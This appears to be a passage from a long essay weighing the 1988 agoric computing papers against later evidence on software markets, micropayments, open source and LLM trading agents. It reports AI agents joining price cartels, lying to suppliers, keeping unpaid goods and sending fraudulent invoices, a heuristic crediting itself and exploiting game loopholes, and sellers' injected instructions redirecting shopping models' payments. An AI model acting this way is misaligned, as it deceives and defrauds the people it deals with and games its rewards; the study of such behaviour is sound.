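These results fit the 1988 proposal fairly well. The escalator auction gives a sleeping program something like a fresh chance, because its bid keeps rising. But the no-loss limit is harder to reproduce. A computer can stop a program from spending money it doesn't have, but it can stop the program from paying more for a time slice than the work is worth only if somebody has estimated that worth. Gode and Sunder gave every program its value, while the default rule in *Incentive Engineering* has programs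 keep raising their bids whatever the price. Laboratory markets also usually trade a single standard good, whereas an object in an agoric system would have to choose between services that differ in speed and quality.

### Business agents

Miller and Drexler wanted even small objects to sell services on the open market, where they might meet sophisticated and malicious objects. They therefore proposed business agents, which are objects that handle pricing, buying and negotiating for other objects. The programmer would give a new object its agents when creating it. Many objects would share each agent and split the cost of its expertise.

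The proposal's most detailed example is an agent for lookup tables. Programmers can build a lookup table in many ways, some faster and some more compact. Normally they make a fixed choice when they write the program. In an agoric system, the program would request a table from an agent, much as a home buyer goes to a real-estate agent. The request might specify that the program will often look up entries in random order. The agent could also supply a trial table that records how the program uses it, and switch to a better kind once a pattern is clear.

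Suppose a fast table takes 10 blocks of memory and 1 millisecond per lookup, while a compact one takes 4 blocks and 3 milliseconds. The program makes 20 lookups an hour, and processor time costs 1 unit per millisecond. The hourly cost then depends on the rent for memory:

| Rent per block | Fast table | Compact table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 8 + 60 = 68 |
| 10 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 40 + 60 = 100 |

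When the rent rises from 2 to 10, the agent can save 20 units an hour by switching to the compact table. A switch that costs 50 units pays off only if the rent stays high for more than two and a half hours.

The inventor of a new kind of table could pay lookup-table agents to test it. If it did well, programs would soon be using a table invented after they started running. Agents could also use prices to influence their customers. For example, a table that several machines can change has to stay in one place, which makes reading it slow for distant users. Its owner could charge a high retainer fee for the right to change it. Once every user had given up that right, the table could send each of them a copy.

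A program still has to choose an agent. Miller and Drexler suggested agents that select other agents, and more general managers that also set prices and negotiate contracts. Something then has to choose the manager, which could lead to an endless regress, so they proposed that the programmer give each object a fixed manager. Different objects would have different managers, and competition would tend to eliminate the objects with poor ones. This means an object never has to judge a manager, as long as its customers notice bad results and go elsewhere.

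### Trust between strangers' programs

Managers would need to know which suppliers to trust. Miller and Drexler distinguished between negative reputation systems, in which customers avoid sellers known for bad service, and positive ones, in which they look for sellers they have reason to expect good service from. A negative system fails when new names are easy to get, because a program that has cheated its customers can return under another name. Under a positive system, a program gains nothing by changing its name. Such a system only requires that no program can pose as another, which capabilities and public-key cryptography can ensure.

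Newcomers have no track record, but they can post a cash bond that they lose if they perform badly. If a program could gain 40 units by cheating and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the bond must be more than 80 units for cheating to lose money on average. Both sides also have to trust a third party to hold the bond and judge the work, which may be difficult if the service is hard to assess.

Miller and Drexler expected companies to sell information about reputations, as credit-rating agencies and consumer magazines do. A reviewer would pose as an ordinary customer to get a typical sample of a service. Ordinary customers would like sellers to mistake them for reviewers. Miller and Drexler quoted a restaurant critic who said, "If someone claims to be me, he's not!" If both reviewers and customers stay anonymous, the seller can't tell them apart and so has a reason to treat all of them well.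 The method works less well against a seller that is honest with small orders but cheats on a rare large one, because reviewers can't afford many large orders.

Malone thought these precautions would be unnecessary because people could build programs that didn't exploit each other, but Miller and Drexler did not expect rival programmers to do this. Neither side anticipated programs whose behavior their own programmers could not fully predict.

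### Language models as buyers and sellers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read an offer, bargain in plain English and plan ahead. They are far more capable than the traders of 1988, so one might expect them to do well in Smith's market. Struski and colleagues tried three of them, with ten runs each. In every round, a randomly chosen trader could make an offer, and this repeated up to 300 times. The results for the first and fifth rounds were:

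| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 47%, then 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 83%, then 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 79%, then 91% |
| Smith's volunteers | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | not given |

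GPT-5.4 did worst because its traders improved their offers by only $0.01 at a time and mostly refused to trade until the gap between bids and asking prices had nearly closed, by which time the round was often over. In its worst round, the traders achieved only 36% of the possible gain, or about $2.70 out of $7.50. Struski and colleagues acknowledged that more turns might have led to more trades. The smallest model did best, though they had not designed the experiment to test the effect of size.

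Gode and Sunder's random programs came closer to full efficiency than any of these models. The comparison is rough because the two markets had different rules, but random bidders do have an advantage in never holding out for a better price.

Some language models also break the no-loss rule. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers. In some conditions, the sellers traded at a loss. In one condition with reputations, customers kept returning to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

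### Choosing a supplier

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with choices closer to those a business agent would face. In its larger version, models shop for 100 customers, and other models represent 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with live music. The shopping model searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. A purchase has value only if it meets all the customer's requirements, and the customer's gain is that value minus the price.

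When the experimenters gave each shopping model the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

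Every model strongly favored the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that arriving first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This is a serious problem for a market that relies on prices, because a seller gains more by answering quickly than by charging less. A few lines of ordinary code can fix it by collecting three offers, discarding any that miss a requirement and taking the cheapest, so a simple agent of the 1988 kind could do this part of the job better than the models.

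Sellers could also manipulate some of the models. The experimenters added to a business's description fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or text written as instructions to the shopping model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the inserted instructions often redirected all payments to the manipulative business. Encapsulation doesn't prevent this manipulation, because a language model has to read its messages, and reading them can change what it does.

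People can also talk models into bad deals. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold high-margin items at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

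### Would customers notice a bad agent?

A market among Anthropic employees went much better. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week with no human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

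The company also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

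People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This weakens Miller and Drexler's answer to the regress of managers. Competition eliminates bad agents only if somebody can tell that they are bad, and the person who got $38 for the bike had no way of knowing about the $65. The anonymous reviewers Miller and Drexler proposed could help by giving many agents the same task and publishing the results.

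### Cartels and invented quotes

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, describes its simulation in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model starts with a vending machine and $500 and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In another version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. In a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, a cent below the agreed minimum (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

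Researchers cannot always tell collusion between models from poor trading. Some have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues warned that this assumes models that aren't colluding would reach the competitive price, and theirs did not.

Lies are easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Protecting ownership can't prevent bluffing about prices, but a supplier that could check past prices would not fall for it.

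Malone's claim is partly right. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, so its makers had removed one kind of misconduct while leaving another. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the most money, an average of $15,515. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, lied. Miller and Drexler expected dishonest programs to reflect their authors' motives. Here the models were told only to make money, and those that lied came up with the lies themselves, so customers would need the protection of reputations and bonds even if every author meant well.

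### Real businesses, and the cost of the trader

Models have so far done badly with real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. One, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done, and the experimenters immediately voided them. Under the capability rules proposed in 1988, it could have contacted only objects that somebody had given it access to.

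Andon Labs ran a stricter test with newer models in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 lost money. Fable's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of about $203, while Astra's made no sales and lost only $89. Few new companies would show a profit after 77 hours, so this is weak evidence of how the models would do over a year. Finding customers for a new product is also much harder than buying memory at a posted price.

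The models' running costs matter more for the 1988 design. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the seven models used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent only $360 on transactions. A simulated year of vending costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Those fees may be acceptable for a business that earns over $14,000. But a language model would use far more processor time to choose a bid for one time slice than the slice provides, so simple programs would still have to do the bidding. A language model could act as their business agent, estimating what a job is worth, setting a spending limit and choosing an escalator before the auction runs without it.

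## Would paying for each use lead to better software?

Miller and Drexler expected a market among programs to change how programmers earn money. In 1988, most software companies charged for each copy. Under a charge-per-use system, a customer pays each time a program runs, and part of the money goes to whoever wrote any other programs it calls. *Markets and Computation* quotes a 1968 complaint by the mathematician Richard Hamming that programmers kept redoing each other's work in trivially different ways instead of building on it. Miller and Drexler suspected that selling copies had done more to cause this than any technical obstacle.

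### Five components in one program

Suppose somebody writes a simple program that uses five sophisticated programs as components, each of which sells for $200 a copy. A customer might buy the new program just to get one of the components, so no owner wants to license a component for much less than $200. If the author adds $20 for the new work, a copy costs $1,020, even for somebody who will use it only twice.

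Now suppose that each component charges $0.40 per use and the author charges $0.04. Leaving aside the cost of computing, each run costs $2.04:

| Number of runs | Charge per copy | Charge per use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,020 | $4.08 |
| 500 | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| 2,000 | $1,020 | $4,080 |

If a program that sold for $1,020 instead charges $2.04 per run, its owners earn the same as before from a customer who runs it 500 times, and they gain occasional customers who would never have paid the full price. Heavy users will skip any run worth less than $2.04 to them, but Miller and Drexler thought this loss would probably be smaller than the gain from new users. They pointed to the first Xerox copier, which was too expensive to sell outright and succeeded because Xerox charged for its use.

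Miller and Drexler also expected charging per use to increase competition. Someone who has bought a program can keep using it for free, but has to pay the full price of a rival to switch. With charging per use, a customer can try the rival for the price of one use, although they may still have to convert files and learn new commands.

Simmel and Godard reported that many analysts made a similar diagnosis, blaming the lack of an open market for components on collecting payment on delivery. Erickson wrote in *If You Wanna Play, You're Gonna Have to Pay* that the programming pioneer Brad Cox wanted to measure the worth of code by how much people used it, and compared this to the way the music industry charged radio stations.

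Charging per use does not completely solve the problem of component prices adding up, however. Suppose customers would run a program 12 times a day if it were free, and one time fewer for each dollar added to the price. A single owner of all five components would earn the most by charging $6, which brings 6 runs and $36 a day. If the components have five owners, and each sets the best price given what the others charge, they settle at $2 each. The program then costs $10 and runs only twice a day, and the owners share $20. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1838. Owners can avoid it by negotiating a joint price, but Miller and Drexler wanted to spare them this. Competition from similar components would also help.

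Another reason to divide programs up was to make them harder to steal. If a program's parts belong to different owners and run on many machines, a thief has to break into all those machines. Miller and Drexler compared this to stealing a railroad instead of a car. But an attacker who only wants to do damage may need just one part. Black Duck (2026), a software security company, reported that 65% of organizations had suffered an attack through their software suppliers in the past year. Often the attackers had published a malicious component and waited for programmers to use it.

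### Selling answers instead of knowledge

Miller and Drexler wanted people to earn money from their knowledge in the same way. Many AI programs of the time relied on rules that programmers had laboriously collected from specialists. The AI researcher Mark Stefik called for a "knowledge medium" that would combine knowledge from people across society. Miller and Drexler shared his aim but thought selling the knowledge itself would have the same drawbacks as selling copies of programs.

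Suppose an engineer knows how to diagnose faulty pumps and sells the rules to a factory for $1,000. The factory can resell them for $500, and that buyer can resell them for even less. An engineer who expects this has little reason to write the rules down. If the engineer instead puts them in a program that charges $5 per use, every factory can afford a diagnosis, and the rules stay secret. The engineer's income lasts until somebody else works out equally good rules and competition lowers the price.

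Companies that sell access to language models do much the same by keeping the models on their own machines and charging for answers. Customers can still use the answers to train a rival model. The incentive to contribute knowledge is mostly missing, because the models learned from text written by huge numbers of people, few of whom earn anything when a model answers a question.

### Components that cost nothing

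Programmers did eventually build on each other's work on a large scale, but mostly with free components. Open-source software comes with a license that lets anyone use, change and share the code. Black Duck's *The OSSRA report* gives figures from the company's software audits, many of which were done for companies planning to buy another company. In 2015, open source made up 35% of a typical application, with 105 components on average. By 2025, those figures were over 70% and 981 components. The number of components rose by another 30% in the following year, and Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report* says that 98% of audited codebases contain open source.

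If each of those 981 components had cost $1 a copy, the licenses for one application would have cost $981. This supports Miller and Drexler's claim that charging for copies blocks reuse. But making components free also removes that obstacle, without metering or copy protection, and helps occasional users more than charging per use would.

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that writing the widely used open-source software again would cost $4.15 billion. They put its value to the companies that use it at $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for that value. The estimate is so large because the economists assumed that each company would have to replace the software for itself, so it does not measure what companies would pay in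 a market. The economists also estimated, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

Miller and Drexler knew that universities rewarded useful software with reputation, but companies now contribute code as well. One reason is that a company that keeps its changes to a component private has to add them again to every new version. In a survey of 567 organizations described by Wladawsky-Berger, companies maintained an average of 86 private versions, and each took about 60 hours of work per release. The respondents estimated that contributing code brought benefits worth 3.6 times its cost.

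Royalties might have paid for better maintenance. Black Duck found that 93% of the codebases it audited contained components that nobody had worked on for two years. Some of these may be finished, but in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*, a Black Duck manager says that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of projects. Payment for use would have sent money to the components that people rely on most. The money would probably have gone to few people, since Hoffmann and his coauthors attribute 96% of the value to 5% of the developers.

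Charging separately for a thousand components would also use a lot of computation. Miller and Drexler suggested a compiler that merges components into a single program and removes the accounting between them. The components' owners would divide the income in roughly the same proportions as before. Since the merged program would cost less to run, there would be more left to divide, and no owner would have to earn less.

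### Metered software

Charging per use did become common for software that runs on the seller's machines. Cloud companies rent out processors and storage by time and amount, and many other companies charge for each request to their programs. For example, Dune, which provides data about blockchains, sells queries to AI agents at $0.05 a credit without requiring an account. AI companies charge programmers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives typical costs of $0.02 for answering a question and $0.08 for writing code.

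These services use two parts of the 1988 mechanism, metering and remote execution. The customer never receives the program, so the seller needs no opaque box to prevent copying.

Royalties rarely flow down a chain of components, however. A company that builds a product on a language model pays for tokens and can pass the cost on to its customers, so the chain of payments has only one or two links. Developers of the open-source components in the product and in the model's software get nothing for each use. Prices also seldom move with demand. Except for some spare cloud capacity, sellers usually post a price and keep it the same on busy days, so the price gives customers no reason to postpone less urgent work.

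Metering is also hard to combine with encapsulation, because a customer who pays for the computation a service uses cannot check the bill if that computation is hidden. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) treats this as a limit on any system that charges by consumption for hidden computation. A fixed price for each answer avoids the problem, but the seller then has to predict the cost.

### Why people dislike small payments

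In *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments*, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, called the Agorics Papers the most advanced proposal for very fine-grained markets in computing resources. But he doubted that cheaper payment technology would make tiny payments popular. He argued that a buyer has to decide whether each purchase is worth its price, and that deciding takes effort. Suppose a web page costs 1 cent and the reader takes five seconds to decide whether to buy it. If the reader's time is worth $18 an hour, those five seconds are worth 2.5 cents, more than the price of the page.

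A customer whose bill shows only a total cannot tell whether it includes many small overcharges, but few people will read a list of ten thousand charges. In the 1988 design, programs would make most of the payments, but the user would still pay the total and have to judge whether it was reasonable.

Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, a later paper that cites Miller and Drexler, describes a flat fee as a kind of insurance. A customer who does not know how much of a service they will need next month can at least know what they will pay.

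*The case against micropayments* (Odlyzko, 2003) added evidence that people will even pay extra for a flat rate, which phone companies had first noticed about a century earlier. In 1996, a customer of the internet provider AOL complained that the company was cheating her with its hourly charges. The head of AOL checked her account and told her that she would pay more under the flat rate of $19.95 a month, but she replied that she didn't care. After AOL switched to flat rates, the average time subscribers spent online tripled within a year. Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that abandoning metering raises use by 50% to 200%.

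This suggests that Miller and Drexler underestimated how much use a charge would discourage. If another run costs the seller almost nothing, most of the value of the lost use is wasted. Metering makes more sense for language models, because every answer uses expensive computing.

Sellers also have a reason to bundle products instead of charging for each one. Suppose one customer values a word processor at $10 and a spreadsheet at $4, and another values them the other way round. The seller can make at most $20 by selling the products separately, at $10 each. Selling them as a $14 bundle brings in $28, and both customers get both products.

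Odlyzko argued mainly against payments made at the moment of purchase. He excluded metered use that is billed later, as with electricity, though he expected subscriptions to be more important than that too. Token billing usually works like the electricity bill. AI companies generally charge programmers by the token and offer ordinary users a monthly subscription to the same models, which fits what Szabo and Odlyzko observed about people.

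### Can software agents do the deciding?

A program can compare prices thousands of times an hour without tiring, so the mental effort may matter only when people do the buying. Szabo had considered this reply and objected that customers could not easily tell whether an agent that somebody else had programmed was acting in their interest. They would also find it hard to explain their tastes to the agent, since people often don't know what they like until they see it. This objection is stronger for an agent that buys music for someone than for one that buys data for a calculation. Szabo suggested charging for an agent's purchases through either a flat fee or a charge per unit with a fixed upper limit, like a phone card.

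Today's payment systems for agents work much like the phone card. A developer gives an agent an allowance, and the agent spends it without asking for approval of each purchase. The most widely used system is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When a program requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed payment authorization, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Payments are usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

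Card payments would be too expensive for pay-per-use software. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, which is about six times the price of a 5-cent purchase.

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported figures from the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, the main blockchain for x402. The total number of payments there grew from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million little more than a year later, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The largest category was the use of AI models, according to FintecDaily.

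Most of these payments are weak evidence of demand, however. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. It classed 21% as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked. The study could confirm only $187,861 in payments from apparently independent buyers to services listed in the system's catalog, though independent trade could have totaled as much as $20.3 million.

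Payments by ordinary scripts look the same on a blockchain as payments by AI agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains, of which $25.6 million looked like real commerce. Agents seemed to account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of this commerce, about $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. If an agent always pays the same price, Hodge's method counts it as a script, so the estimate may miss some agents.

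Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, provides a way to verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase, and it can use x402 to make the payment. Unlike x402's, its total volume is not publicly visible. AP2 partly addresses Szabo's worry about whose interests an agent serves, but a user can authorize a purchase that turns out to be bad. In Microsoft's simulated market, for example, the shopping models usually took the first offer they received, and those purchases would still have had valid authorization.

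A rival to x402 from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

Software can now make payments of a few cents cheaply. Miller and Drexler had assumed this would be possible but had not worked out how. The rest of their mechanism is still mostly missing from x402. If components earned royalties, money would pass through one seller to another, but Ling and colleagues found almost none that did. Sellers can let the charge vary up to a limit the buyer has approved, but the 11 addresses that advertised this option had earned at most $1,041 in total. Small sellers have not earned much from fixed prices either. The catalog's 25,163 offers on Base listed only 811 payment recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those 624 had earned less than $4.

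## Would a market among programs evolve intelligence?

Miller and Drexler wanted payments to select among programs as well as reward programmers. If programs that earn money spread and those that lose it disappear, a market might improve its own software, including in ways nobody planned. They did not think an agoric system needed artificial intelligence to work, but they thought building such a system might speed up progress toward artificial intelligence. *Comparative Ecology* gives the evolutionary argument. It treats a market as an ecosystem, meaning any set of evolving things that interact under a framework of rules, and argues that the rules determine which strategies last.

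### Strategies that last

The simplest ecosystem in the paper is a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized. Two programs played each other over a series of moves. In each move, each program chose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. In a single move, defecting scores more whatever the other program does. But the games averaged 200 moves, and programs could respond to what had happened earlier. Axelrod held the tournament twice, and a simple program called TIT FOR TAT won both times. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

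Miller and Drexler called a program that defects first a con man, and one that never retaliates a sucker. In a game of exactly 200 moves, the simplest programs of each kind would score as follows:

| Program | Against TIT FOR TAT | Against a con man | Against a sucker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | 600 | 199 | 600 |
| Con man (always defects) | 204 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sucker (always cooperates) | 600 | 0 | 600 |

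Axelrod also simulated a population in which each program's score determined how many copies it had in the next generation. Con men spread quickly by exploiting suckers, but then ran out of suckers, and TIT FOR TAT drove the con men to extinction.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no other strategy can invade a population that it dominates. A lone TIT FOR TAT player cannot spread among con men, because it scores 199 per game and they score 200. A small group can, because its members score 600 against each other. By the figures in the table, the group only has to exceed about 1 in 400 of the population. Con men cannot invade TIT FOR TAT in the same way. But suckers do as well as TIT FOR TAT when there are no con men, so their numbers can drift upward until con men can do well again.

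Miller and Drexler used the same reasoning to compare nature with markets. Animals can take food by force, so evolution favors "teeth and armor", their term for any means of attack or defense, including the legs of cheetahs and gazelles. Even trees are in an arms race, growing huge trunks only to avoid their neighbors' shade. In a market where programs cannot seize each other's property, a program has to offer something in exchange for what it needs. Miller and Drexler expected the stable strategy in such a market to be "productive and wary". Wary customers would leave dishonest sellers, driving them out of business.

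This argument compares real nature with an idealized market that is assumed to have no theft. It also depends on customers staying wary, which is costly. Suppose checking a seller costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 if the seller is a cheat. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of sellers cheat. When fraud becomes rarer than that, customers save money by not checking, and fraud becomes profitable again. Reputation services can make checking cheaper, but such a market would probably settle at a low level of fraud instead of eliminating it.

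### EURISKO's parasites

Lenat's program EURISKO consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created and judged other heuristics. One heuristic was to replace a function with another that often does the same job using fewer resources. Each heuristic had a worth score that affected how much processing it received. The maximum was 1,000, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. EURISKO also recorded who or what had created each concept. At first this was always Lenat, but heuristics gradually took over the creation of new concepts.

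In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a new heuristic that quickly reached a worth of 999. He was excited but could not see what it did so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could modify the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally made a small part of the code that heuristics could not modify.

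*Comparative Ecology* describes such heuristics as parasites, and objects that Lenat's solution prevents the protected part from improving. The solution also works only if every rule that assigns worth is in that part. Even if no heuristic could reward itself, heuristics in a group could reward each other. For example, a heuristic that a judge always favors would benefit from passing some of its resources back to that judge, to give the judge more influence.

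Miller and Drexler proposed replacing scores with a conserved currency, which heuristics could pay to each other but not create. A heuristic that judged others could still trade payments with one it favored, but processing costs would use up their money unless somebody outside the group paid them, just as rent uses up the money of a loop of objects that nothing else refers to. The system would not need a way to identify parasites or a definition of a good heuristic.

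New money would come from an outside funder, ultimately the human users, who would pay only for final results. Inside the system, heuristics could invest in work that had not yet paid off. A heuristic that created other heuristics would earn royalties from the useful ones.

### What a conserved currency cannot prevent

Conserving currency stops programs from creating money but not from getting it dishonestly. Lenat's parasite could have survived under the new rules if the funder had paid every program listed as a discoverer. It would still have added its name to the list, and the money it received would have come from outside the system.

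A funder can also be disappointed by a program that does exactly what it was paid to do. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a tournament of Traveller, a game of space combat. Most of the other entrants had about 20 large ships with huge weapons. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored with many small weapons, and it won in 1981. It relied partly on loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of 10, for example from 370 to 100, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, and the first hit made no difference. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO designed a new fleet that won again the next year.

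Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes rather than naval insights, which did not bother him because his goal was to win. But a navy that used this game to decide which programs to fund would have paid for the same loopholes. It could have revised its criteria, as the organizers did, but only after noticing the problem.

EURISKO also had human help. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Miller and Drexler saw him as already acting as a human funder.

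### Programs that own their earnings

Human markets also select ideas, such as ways to organize a factory. Miller and Drexler called this an indirect market, because the money goes to the people who use an idea and the idea cannot own anything. People may fail to copy a successful idea, or copy it badly. In a direct market, a successful program would own its earnings, buy more processor time and make copies of itself, some with small changes.

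Suppose running one copy of a program costs 100 units a week. Each copy of program A earns 120 a week, and each copy of B earns 105. If both programs spend all their earnings on running copies, after ten weeks A has about six copies for each one it started with, and B has fewer than two. A spreads faster even if nobody notices that it is better. But if A earns more because it cheats, it will spread just as fast until its customers find out.

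Today's language models are in an indirect market. Their revenue goes to the companies that own them, and those companies decide what to train next.

Miller and Drexler thought a direct market could exclude theft and pollution, but they left four problems open:

- **Fraud.** To ban it, the system would have to understand every promise that one program makes to another, although programs may use many different protocols.
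- **Slumps.** They could not tell whether slumps would be severe or would not happen at all, and suggested building a market without safeguards to find out.
- **Monopoly.** Someone would first have to define an industry and decide which practices are unfair.
- **Public goods.** These benefit programs whether or not they have paid, so each program has a reason to let others pay.

Miller and Drexler knew of no strong example of a public good in computing. Security repairs to free software now look like one, since everyone who uses a component benefits from a repair but few pay for it.

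They were wary of letting programs vote on such matters. If each object had one vote, programs would create vast numbers of objects just to vote. They preferred to let objects choose among competing sets of rules, so that the rules themselves would evolve.

### Is a market itself intelligent?

*Comparative Ecology* imagines putting an ecosystem in a box and passing problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can solve very few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy. A box containing a person can solve many more, and a box containing an industrial civilization can solve even more. Miller and Drexler therefore thought human society was arguably the most intelligent system known.

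Miller and Drexler measured the intelligence of a society, like that of a person, by the range of goals achieved, and by speed and efficiency. They did not mean that society has a mind or a goal of its own. A society can pursue goals set by its members, just as someone taking an intelligence test pursues goals set by the examiner. They answered the complaint that committees and crowds are stupid by pointing out that not every part of an intelligent system has to be intelligent.

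A more serious objection is that the civilization in the box already contains intelligent people. Its achievements show that institutions can combine intelligence, but not that a market can produce it from simple programs. The market also isn't responsible for everything a society achieves, since much of the work happens inside companies and universities that direct their own members. The measure also overlooks how goals are chosen, since a market may be very good at achieving what people can pay for while doing nothing about goals that nobody funds.

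### Learning through internal markets

Several researchers have tried to make simple programs learn by trading. The main difficulty is credit assignment, working out which steps deserve credit for a success. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that if winning a chess game took a million decisions, giving each one a millionth of the credit would be hopelessly slow. Miller and Drexler expected objects to negotiate the division of credit and to get better at this through competition.

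John Holland had already tried a simpler scheme, the bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001). Rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. Suppose one rule makes a robot open a door and a second makes it walk through to a reward of 100 units. Each rule starts with 100 units and bids a tenth of what it has. On the first attempt, the second rule pays 10 units to the first and collects the reward, which leaves it with 190. On the next attempt it pays 19, which passes some of the reward to the rule that opened the door.

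Holland's system did not conserve money, and rules that were active at the same time usually shared the reward. A rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment. The system rarely produced stable chains of more than a few rules.

Eric Baum designed a system named Hayek to fix these faults. In the first version, presented in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), new agents could enter the market only if they were more useful than their direct competitors. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) cited Miller and Drexler for Hayek's basic rules: everything belongs to some agent, all trades are voluntary, and trading never creates or destroys money.

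The agents are small programs that begin as random code. In each auction, they bid for ownership of the whole problem. The winner pays the previous owner, makes some moves, then sells the problem to the next winner. An agent that buys a problem for 40 units and improves it might sell it for 46, while one that makes it worse might get only 30. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lose their starting money disappear.

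The main test was to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks, with a reward only at the end. The researchers also tried Rubik's cube and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a traffic jam. They compared Hayek with a neural network and with genetic programming, which evolves programs without a market:

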